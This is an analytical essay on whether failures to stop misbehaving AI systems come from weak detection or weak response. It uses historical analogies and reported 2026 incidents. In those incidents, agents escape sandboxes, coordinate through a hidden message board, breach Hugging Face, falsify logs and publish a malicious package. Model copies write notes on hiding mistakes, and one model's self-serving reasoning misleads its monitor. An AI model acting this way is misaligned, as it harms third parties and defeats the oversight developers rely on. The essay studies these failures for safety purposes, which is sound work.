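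Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a more recent case in which good detection wasn't enough. A former American intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that American agencies identified the likely invasion and its timing, then published much of what they knew. But governments imposed the most consequential sanctions, and substantially increased lethal aid, only after Russian forces crossed the border. He concludes that analysis is "rarely" the bottleneck.

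He spent almost three decades in the intelligence community, and nearly all his examples are warnings that failed to prevent a crisis, so "rarely" shouldn't be given much weight. Governments may also have held back sanctions to keep them as a threat. Still, Ukraine is evidence that leaders don't always act in time, even when a warning is precise and credible.

### How precise a warning has to be

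Betts and Levite partly disagree about what should count as a warning. Knowing that Japan will probably attack somewhere justifies different actions from knowing that it will attack Hawaii on Sunday.

Suppose a country knows that an enemy will attack one of its ten bases in the next ten weeks, with every base and week equally likely. Keeping a base on full alert for a week uses resources worth 5 units and prevents the whole loss from an attack, which would otherwise be 100 units. The chance of an attack on any one base in any one week is 1%, so a full alert saves 1 unit on average and uses 5. The commanders would be right to refuse it, even though the warning is true. If a better source then names a base and a week with 60% confidence, a full alert there saves 60 units on average, far more than the 5 it uses.

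The vague warning can still justify a cheaper response. If extra patrols cost 0.5 units a week and prevent 60% of the loss, they save 0.6 units on average, so they are worth running at every base. Wohlstetter wanted governments to arrange this kind of action in advance.

Whether someone dismissed a warning therefore depends on which actions were available to them. A leader who refuses a full alert on vague evidence may have judged well, but refusing patrols as well would be a mistake. Better detection helps by making strong action worthwhile, and less disruptive responses can let leaders act on weak evidence.

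### Plots that somebody stopped

Erik Dahl, a political scientist and US Navy veteran, approached the dispute by studying attacks that failed. He thinks Wohlstetter was wrong about Pearl Harbor and that the main problem, both there and before the attacks of 11 September 2001, was a lack of specific intelligence, according to a review on the CIA's website, *Constructing Cassandra*. But he argued in a 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, that prevention needs both precise tactical warning and decision-makers who are receptive to it.

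*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against Americans between 1987 and October 2010. The plotters tried and failed in 15 cases and called the plot off in nine. Police, intelligence services or others outside the group thwarted 128, and the reasons for the remaining 24 were unclear. The table shows what helped to stop the 128. Some plots count in more than one row.

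| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic (89) | Overseas (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or public tips | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with officials | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or security work overseas | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

A plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, where all five steps worked, is typical of the top row. In January 2006 some men took a videotape to an electronics shop to have it copied onto a DVD. An employee saw men on it chanting and firing what he thought were automatic rifles. Unsure what to do, he talked it over with his family that night. He decided that judging the threat was "not my job or decision to make", told his managers and called the police. The police passed a copy of the tape to state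 officials, who passed it to the FBI. The FBI placed two informants in the group, watched it for 15 months, and arrested the men when two of them tried to buy machine guns.

Dahl's figures support putting effort into detection, but they give little support for developing new methods. Informants and tips are old tools, and using more of them is closer to extending coverage than to detection research. Tips also depend on response, since a tip is useless unless somebody takes the call and passes the information on.

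Dahl acknowledges that he studied only plots that failed, so he can't tell whether informants were equally common around attacks that succeeded. At least one successful attack, the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, did have an informant nearby. Emad Salem had been reporting to the FBI on associates of the bombers, but the FBI dropped him in 1992, months before the attack. In June 1993 the FBI used him again to break up a plot to bomb several New York landmarks. In the Belfer Center brief, Dahl says the World Trade Center bombing pushed the authorities to look for similar groups and encouraged senior officials to listen. Both detection and response improved, so we can't tell from the foiled plot which mattered more.

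Some of the 176 plots might also never have led to an attack, even if no one had intervened. In 2002 the FBI arrested six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an Al Qaeda training camp. An anonymous letter had led the FBI to them, but investigators found no firm evidence that they intended an attack. Counting such cases as prevented attacks makes both detection and response look more effective than they were.

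### Insiders

An employee who turns against an organisation is perhaps the closest human parallel to a misaligned AI system inside a company. Both have legitimate access, do useful work, and may know how they are monitored. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected such cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). One of their ten lessons is that organisations shouldn't assume they will read red flags properly. They illustrate it with Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009.

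*A Ticking Time Bomb* (2011), a report by the Senate's homeland security committee, has enough detail to follow the warnings through the five steps. Signs existed. Hasan had made statements during his medical training that seemed to justify suicide bombing, and from December 2008 he wrote to Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical preacher whom the FBI was already investigating. People observed both, since an instructor and a colleague each called Hasan a "ticking time bomb" and the FBI intercepted his messages.

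Some FBI agents recognized the warning signs better than others. Agents in San Diego thought the first messages deserved a closer look and asked their colleagues in Washington to check. An investigator there spent about four hours on it. He read Hasan's army evaluations, which were full of praise, and decided he was not a threat. The San Diego agents thought this inquiry was not thorough enough but did not press the matter.

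Escalation failed because the FBI and the army each had only part of the evidence. The investigator didn't interview Hasan or anyone who worked with him, so the FBI didn't learn what his colleagues had heard, and his superiors didn't learn about the messages. The army took no decisive action against him, and it promoted him to major and sent him to Fort Hood.

Almost all of this was a failure of response, but it is not proof that hidden opponents are mainly a response problem, because Hasan barely hid. He said alarming things in front of other officers, so his case is better evidence about how organisations treat awkward colleagues than about how they deal with skilled concealment.

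Detection failed at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, where an engineer named Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. He took it in small amounts over several months because he knew the plant wrote off small losses as normal waste. No alarm went off and no colleague reported him. Police caught him by accident when they arrested him at a railway station with neighbours who had been stealing batteries. Better managers would have made no difference unless they had also changed how the plant measured its uranium.

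Bunn and Sagan write that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other known thefts, nobody noticed the material was missing until it turned up somewhere else. Detection failed in these cases, and investigators know about them only because the thieves or their buyers were clumsy afterwards.

### Software that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest match to evaluation awareness. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesels in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

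The cars passed their laboratory tests, so testing them more often in the laboratory would not have helped. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on real roads, using portable equipment to measure their exhaust. The group expected to show that diesels sold in America were clean. Instead, the engineers reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen had exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit.

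The cheating had gone undiscovered for more than five years, and it took another 16 months to get the company to admit it publicly. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models without a proper explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the Californians what the software did. The company formally admitted it in early September, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the violation public on 18 September.

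For most of that period, detection was the main obstacle, and a study that cost well under $100,000 removed it. But the science was not especially new. European Commission researchers had tested diesel cars with portable equipment and reported in 2011 that the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits allowed. American regulators had known since the 1990s that manufacturers might program engines to behave differently in tests, because they had caught several truck engine makers doing it. Regulators could have added road tests to their checks on cars years earlier.

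Some people inside Volkswagen also knew. When the company pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that engineers had objected to the software in 2006 and that a senior manager had told them to continue and not to get caught.

### The cases nobody found

Even where opponents were hiding, detection was not the only failure in any of these fields. Smirnov and the early years of the Volkswagen fraud come closest to being failures of detection alone, but at Volkswagen more than a year of argument followed after the problem was exposed. This evidence is limited because a list of cases can't include opponents who hid perfectly.

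The gap matters less for attacks than for theft or cheating. Successful surprise attacks, such as Pearl Harbor, are hard to miss, so a list is unlikely to omit them. It is more likely to omit attacks that a warning prevented. If the defender mobilises and the attacker calls off the attack, nobody can prove that the warning was right, as Meneses notes in his review. Governments also keep many successes secret. A list of surprise attacks will therefore make both detection and response look worse than they are.

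Thieves and cheats who succeed may leave no sign that anything happened. Suppose 100 employees in an industry steal secrets, and investigators catch 20 of them. In 15 of those 20 cases, a colleague had reported a concern and nobody followed it up. Dismissed warnings therefore appear in three-quarters of the known cases. If nobody suspected the other 80 thieves, the share across all 100 is 15%. But thieves can escape because someone dismissed a warning, so there could have been dismissed warnings about many of the 80 too. The true share could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, and studying the 20 known cases more closely won't narrow the range.

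Some evidence comes from outside the known cases. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher whom Dahl quotes, says that arrests and interrogations often reveal "far more plots than officials knew about". Many of these were probably only talk, but the authorities' list of plots was still incomplete, even for a threat they were watching closely. In *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson (2017) therefore argue that a full account of the threat must include what opponents planned as well as what they carried out.

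An AI system would also lack many of the weaknesses that expose people. It has no worried relatives who might report it, and it may not need to buy anything from a shopkeeper who could become suspicious. Informants, undercover agents or tips helped stop 66 of the 89 domestic plots in Dahl's data. Without them, the authorities could have counted on stopping only the other 23, about a quarter, plus any of the 66 that had a second source. Investigators can look for debts, grievances or extreme beliefs in people, but nobody knows which signs of motive to look for in a model. If an AI system needs accomplices, it might use copies of itself, which could be less likely than human conspirators to get frightened and confess.

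Developers can investigate a model in ways that police cannot investigate a suspect. They can record everything it writes, put it in the same situation many times, and examine its internal computation. They also decide what it can access. If developers use these advantages, a hidden AI system could be easier to find than a hidden person, though a sufficiently capable system might learn to work around them. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software followed fixed rules and let the car keep polluting while researchers' equipment was attached, but a model that recognised the equipment might have cut emissions during the test.

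Copying a deception increases the effects of both its success and its failure. Volkswagen put the same deceptive software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and it worked for years. Then a road test of two cars began to expose it in all of them.

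## Did the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 fail at detection or at response?

The AI agents behind the most serious incidents of 2026 made little effort to hide from people. They wrote down what they were doing, often in plain English, and investigators could read it afterwards. These incidents show how well companies notice and act on visible warning signs, but not how they would cope with an AI skilled at deception.

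The best documented incident is the breach of Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to measure what its models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software, and used it to reach the internet. Hundreds of them then helped break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, apparently to find something that would help them pass the exercises.

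### Three warnings before the breach

OpenAI staff saw part of the problem three times before the breach began, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What staff saw | What they decided | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped it | 46 |
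| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | 14 |
| 5 July | After an outage, signs that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Responders took the service offline, closed the routes they had found and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

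All three warnings came from people and tools OpenAI already had. In terms of the five steps, each time a sign existed and somebody observed it.

OpenAI has not explained how the team that saw the first signs in May interpreted them, or whom it told. We know more about June, when the responders had the main facts but failed to recognize that they were serious. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test could easily look like it is doing its job, and on-call staff may have had good reason to expect such alerts. But the responders also knew that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to move around the network. The test's design did not allow this, whatever the agents intended.

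By 5 July, escalation was also a problem. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to the outage did not know about the message board or why the agents' messages mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had described it eight days earlier. The warning had not reached the people making the decision, much as United Airlines' warning never reached TWA in 1974.

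In July, staff quickly and competently fixed one software flaw, but they did not change the situation that led agents to look for flaws. They withdrew the shared password that the agents had exploited, blocked the vulnerable part of Artifactory and told the software's maker about the flaw. Agents had still reached the internet again by the first minutes of 8 July, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications when the tests resumed.

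Acting in May might have achieved more than acting in July, because OpenAI trained the model that led the attack during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a task, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Nobody knows how much this contributed, but an early pause could have closed the loophole and kept the model from learning to look for others.

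OpenAI accepts slightly different degrees of blame in the two accounts it published on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter public summary that they "should" have. It also wrote in the summary that weaknesses in escalating and responding to warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on them.

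Hugging Face had a similar problem. *Deviant Machines* quotes the company's engineers as saying that its security software combined the first signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but gave the alert too low a priority and did not page the on-call team. As a result, the people who could stop the attack did not find out in time.

We can't tell from three failures in a row how well OpenAI usually responds to warnings. If failures were independent, a company that handled 95% of its warnings well would mishandle three in a row only once in 8,000 sequences. But these failures were not independent, since all three warnings concerned the same unfamiliar problem, and people who misread it once were likely to misread it again. OpenAI may also have handled many other warnings well, and nobody investigates those. *Deviant Machines* likewise treats the normalisation of deviance at AI companies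 as only a hypothesis, because one episode per organisation can't show that staff repeatedly accepted a growing risk.

### Eleven days without a warning

By contrast, OpenAI has reported no alert or staff observation for 8 to 19 July, when the agents rebuilt their message board, found login details for Hugging Face accounts, broke in and copied private data.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July a security tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, which came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI itself. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials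 after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI therefore made the connection partly by luck. It might have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, although Hugging Face already had the server name and could have made the connection itself.

Even on 19 July, the response took hours. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

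### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now runs on models' written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the main evidence for the view that the incident was a failure of detection.

The page would have given staff a day's notice, which could have been enough to stop the runs. But they had already had 46, 14 and 6 days' notice of closely related behaviour, and the organisation had investigated an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The page might have been clearer than the earlier warnings because it would have included the agents' own description of what they were doing. Whether it would have prevented the breach depends on how the person who received it responded.

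The gap was mostly in coverage. OpenAI already monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. By the test given earlier, the failure was organisational.

The agents' reasoning also seems to have been easy to interpret. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on to get the solution. Others refused to join and wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. A monitor could flag sentences like these without a scientific breakthrough.

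OpenAI's claim is about the monitoring it runs today, not the version it had in early July. During the investigation, it deliberately improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI has partly fitted the monitor to the case it is being judged on. Running an unmodified monitor from June over the same records would show how much coverage alone would have achieved, but OpenAI's accounts give no result for such a test.

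The other complication comes from the training runs in May and June. OpenAI found afterwards that agents in one of the runs behind the attacking model had shared information with one another, and that this became more serious as training went on. OpenAI had monitors on many large training runs at the time but has not said whether this was one of them. If it was, the monitors missed something important and better methods could have helped; otherwise, this was another coverage gap.

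OpenAI also found a way to reduce the danger without relying on a warning. In early experiments, running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI had left such protections out to measure the models' full abilities, which was reasonable but made it much more important to isolate the test.

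### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that some agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally read.

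The investigation had tight limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything not already public. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

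Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The report's scope matters more than any of this for the choice between detection and response. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and the earlier incidents in training. The investigators also worked almost entirely from transcripts dated 7 July or later. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did during the breach, but it can't confirm how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings in May, June and early July, for which we rely mostly on OpenAI's own account.

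### Employees who asked for more monitoring

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees wrote to senior executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This account comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which is based partly on emails that its reporters saw.

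OpenAI answered this specific charge in general terms, saying that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on issues people report to it, according to an AI-generated summary on The Straits Times' copy of the article.

The employees wrote the emails before anyone knew about the breach, so hindsight could not have influenced what they wrote. They also pointed to roughly the weakness that OpenAI later admitted. But the employees may not have had ExploitGym in mind, and executives at a large company probably receive many requests for more safety work, most of which never come to look prophetic.

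The agents went unobserved during the eleven days without a warning because nobody was running a monitor. If the emails did cover tests of this kind, that was partly because executives had put the release date ahead of a warning about monitoring. The failure to observe the agents in July would then have started as a failure to respond some months earlier.

### Anthropic's incidents came to light later

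Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. In each incident a Claude model working on a hacking exercise reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that included a fourth incident, from January.

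The same outside partner had built all four exercises. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

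The incidents were easy to read about afterwards, and Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task when it found that its target was unreachable, and tried to abort seven more times later. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody intervened, and Anthropic did not identify the January incident until August.

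Anthropic's searches also show that a review after an incident can miss relevant transcripts. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It missed a set in which Claude also had access, and staff found these only while assembling material for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

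To find out whether its monitors could have stopped the first three incidents, Anthropic tested them on the transcripts.

| Monitor | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors for escapes from test environments | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Filters that stop users from getting help with hacking | Would have blocked all three |
| Claude Code's check on risky actions | Would have blocked two |
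| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught two, missed Mythos 5 |

The second row is less impressive than it looks, because those filters reacted almost at once to instructions that described a hacking exercise. They would presumably block an honest hacking test as well, and Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag so much. The new live monitors are more useful evidence, but Anthropic built them only recently, so they don't count as methods it already had. The check in Claude Code already existed and would have caught two of the three, though it also raises many flags in hacking tests.

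The fourth row shows a weakness in detection methods. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A monitor that takes a model's explanations at face value can fail this way even when the model hides nothing and is not trying to fool anybody. The model only has to interpret the evidence in a way that suits it and write that interpretation down.

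Anthropic's audits before release had also failed to show that its models could misbehave this severely. Auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no permitted solution. They have since added one, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was simulated.

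The auditors had seen milder versions of this behavior before the incidents came to light. Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to search for users' credentials, and that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. These warning signs suggest that Anthropic knew about the tendency and underestimated how far it could go, though the discovery of worse incidents doesn't by itself show that Anthropic dismissed them.

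Some of the failure was in how the exercises were set up, rather than in monitors or audits. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, as it had intended. Someone could have tested the connection before the exercises started.

### When the first explanation was wrong

Anthropic's first explanation was misleading. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

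Detection research changed its mind. The investigators changed the evidence at particular points in the transcript and reran Mythos 5 from there. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but it mostly went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. Tools for examining the model's internal computation added weak evidence that its stated confidence didn't always match its internal state.

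People had already observed the incidents by then, so this research helped them recognize the problem. It identified a problem with the model in what had looked like a configuration error, and that calls for a different remedy. Someone who had read only the July explanation could reasonably have fixed the network connection and left the training unchanged.

For now, the account of these incidents comes from Anthropic itself. METR has agreed to investigate all four over an initial eight weeks, compared with the six days it had at OpenAI. It will have access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

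### Traces in public records and in training

Some signs were outside the developers' files. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses. *Deviant Machines* recounts that Transluce found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June when AI agents tried to break into providers of public data after failing to get the data normally. One agent was trying to download a file from an Australian government health agency. When the site blocked it, the agent tested the site for a security flaw, then got the same file from a server the agency used to prepare updates. None of the break-in attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two of them to the OpenAI agents by their targets, tactics and timing.

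The records were public, so no one needed a new instrument. But few people would think to search them, and a laboratory that does is working somewhere between coverage and research. Developers also control most sources of evidence about agents, but not these records.

Another case came closer to strategic concealment. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of the model wrote notes to themselves on how to continue a long task and included instructions to hide their mistakes. One copy proposed inventing historical data and disclosing this only if asked. The copies that read the notes often followed them. OpenAI suspects that training had rewarded deceptive answers. A monitor covering 20% of the samples detected the behaviour six weeks later.

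Low coverage may not fully explain the delay. If the notes had appeared in 20 separate samples and the monitor had read one sample in five at random, it would have had about a 1% chance of missing all of them. Either the behaviour was rare at first, or the monitor read some of the notes without flagging them, or it flagged them and nobody followed up. Each case calls for a different remedy. Still, an existing method caught a model that had written instructions to conceal its mistakes, and did so in time for the developer to investigate.

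In one test, someone acted in time. The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 hacking tests in late July, and agents took unauthorised actions in ten of them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Institute had deliberately given the models internet access, unlike in Anthropic's own incidents. In the worst run, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, despite having no special monitor and possibly not knowing that an AI was involved. The maintainer had the authority to reject the code, and no release date depended on accepting it.

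### A chatbot that felt slightly off

The clearest case from 2025 was OpenAI's 25 April update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In an account published the following week, OpenAI said that the model had done well on its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but the testers had not named it as the problem and the release process did not test for it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called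 the wrong decision.

OpenAI dismissed the testers' warning, but the warning was weak. A vague feeling is hard to weigh against a favourable trial, and stopping every release that made somebody uneasy would block most releases. A measurement of sycophancy would have given the testers stronger evidence. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this research wasn't part of its release checks, and the people deciding on the release weren't using it. Improving the test and improving the decision were therefore closely connected.

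### Which step failed in each case

The table classifies each case by the step that failed first. The Hugging Face breach has three rows because different steps failed at different times and at different companies.

| Case | Step that failed first | What existing methods showed, or could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Recognition | Testers noticed something; nobody measured it |
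| OpenAI, 26 May to 7 July 2026 | Recognition, then escalation | Staff saw the message board and the internet access |
| OpenAI, 8 to 19 July 2026 | Observation | Monitors would probably have caught it, but were not running |
| Hugging Face's own alert, July 2026 | Recognition: the software rated the alert too low | Security software had put the signals together |
| Anthropic's four hacking tests | Observation | Transcripts showed it clearly; pre-release audits gave no warning |
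| Probes of public data services | Observation | Public records held the traces |
| Notes about hiding mistakes | Observation, for six weeks | A monitor on part of the training caught it |
| UK AISI's worst test run | None that let the harm through | The maintainer rejected the code |

Observation failed first in four rows and recognition in three. The four observation failures were mostly gaps in coverage. The signs were in transcripts, public records or training samples that nobody was reading or that a monitor only partly covered. New methods would have helped most at Anthropic, where the audits lacked the right scenario and one kind of monitor accepted the model's claims. None of the eight rows provides good evidence of a danger that was undetectable with the methods of the time.

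Judging by these cases alone, extending existing monitors and responding better to what they found would have prevented more harm than inventing new monitors. The balance between coverage and response is less certain, because merging the Hugging Face rows or leaving out the milder cases would change the count. The emails at OpenAI would also move a row from one category to the other if they concerned the relevant tests.

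Most of the evidence also comes from the companies that had the incidents. They chose what to publish and when, and they have an interest in whether detection or response gets the blame. A developer might rather report that it lacked a monitor than that a manager ignored a monitor's warning, since it can announce a new monitor within weeks. To its credit, OpenAI admitted to weak escalation, but it has published far more about what its agents did than about what its staff said to one another.

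Like the accident record, the table leaves out most warnings that led to a quiet fix, and it can't include a system that hid successfully. Of the incidents *Deviant Machines* covers, only those in UK AISI's tests come with a count of all runs, including uneventful ones. The table is therefore only weak evidence that no failures went undetected.

The list of incidents is still growing. Transluce found signs of the same pattern of escalating attempts as early as March 2026, two months before the first message on OpenAI's board. OpenAI says reviewing its agents' activity logs will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of outside organisations its models may have affected.

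## Does better evidence make organisations act?

In the two-step model, *d* and *r* are separate numbers, but one monitor can change both. An engineer who gets a thousand alerts a week will look at each less carefully than one who gets twenty, even under the same rules and the same boss.

### What false alarms do to a response team

Suppose a company's AI agents complete 1,000,000 runs in a week, and something serious happens in 10 of them. The company's monitor catches 90% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags about 1,009 runs, of which 9 are serious, so anyone who checks a flagged run has less than a 1% chance of finding a real problem. If researchers cut the false-flag rate to 0.001%, the monitor would flag about 19 runs, including the same 9 serious ones.

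| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 0.001% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Serious cases found if staff can check 100 alarms | 0.9 | 9 |

The last row assumes that the staff pick alarms at random and always handle a real one correctly. *r* then rises from about 0.1 to 1 while *d* stays at 0.9, even though the staff, rules and management are the same. Raising the noisy monitor's catch rate from 90% to 100% would have increased the number of cases found by only about 0.1.

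The company could hire more people instead. At ten minutes each, 1,009 alarms take about 168 hours to review, which is about a week's work for four people and easily affordable for a large AI developer. But an attack can move faster than a reviewer, so the company may want some alarms to stop a run automatically, before anyone reads them. If each stop wastes $10,000 of computing time and a justified one prevents $200,000 of damage, automatic stopping pays only when more than 5% of alarms are real, so it would be worthwhile with the precise monitor but not with the noisy one.

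A company can also reduce false alarms without any research by raising the threshold for an alert, but it will then miss more real problems. OpenAI's production monitor sometimes gave Astra's sabotage a priority too low to page anyone, which is the kind of miss a high threshold produces. Better methods are valuable because they remove false alarms while losing fewer true ones.

Safer models make the problem worse, because as serious misbehaviour becomes rarer, a monitor has to improve just to keep its alarms equally credible. If 1,000 of the million runs had involved serious misbehaviour, the noisy monitor would have raised about 1,900 alarms, 900 of them true, and they would have been quite believable.

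### Nurses and tornado warnings

Hospitals have lived with noisy monitors for decades. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in total. Most made no sound, but the audible ones still came to 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false.

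That study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to measure this in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. On an ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these needless alarms in the previous two hours. The researchers did not control how many alarms each nurse heard, so busier shifts could explain part of the delay, but the pattern is what one would expect if needless alarms wear people down.

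The evidence on tornadoes is more mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. A survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, reported in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), casts doubt on the obvious explanation that residents had stopped taking shelter. Respondents had little idea how many of their local warnings were false, and the true share did not predict whether they said they took protective action.

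An engineer on call for an AI developer is probably more like the nurse than the resident, because she sees alerts all day and quickly learns how each one turned out. The resident may get only a few tornado warnings a year and never find out where the tornado touched down.

### How noisy are monitors on AI agents?

Published figures differ widely. Codenotary, which sells monitoring software, said its product flagged about 210,000 of the more than 3 million interactions its customers' agents carried out each day, or roughly 7% (Salivio, 2026, *Codenotary flags 210,000 risky AI agent actions daily*). Even at one minute per flag, reading them all would take 3,500 hours a day, though the work would be spread over many customers.

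OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents appears to raise far fewer alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did on a task, in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, around seven a day, and many of those were staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level.

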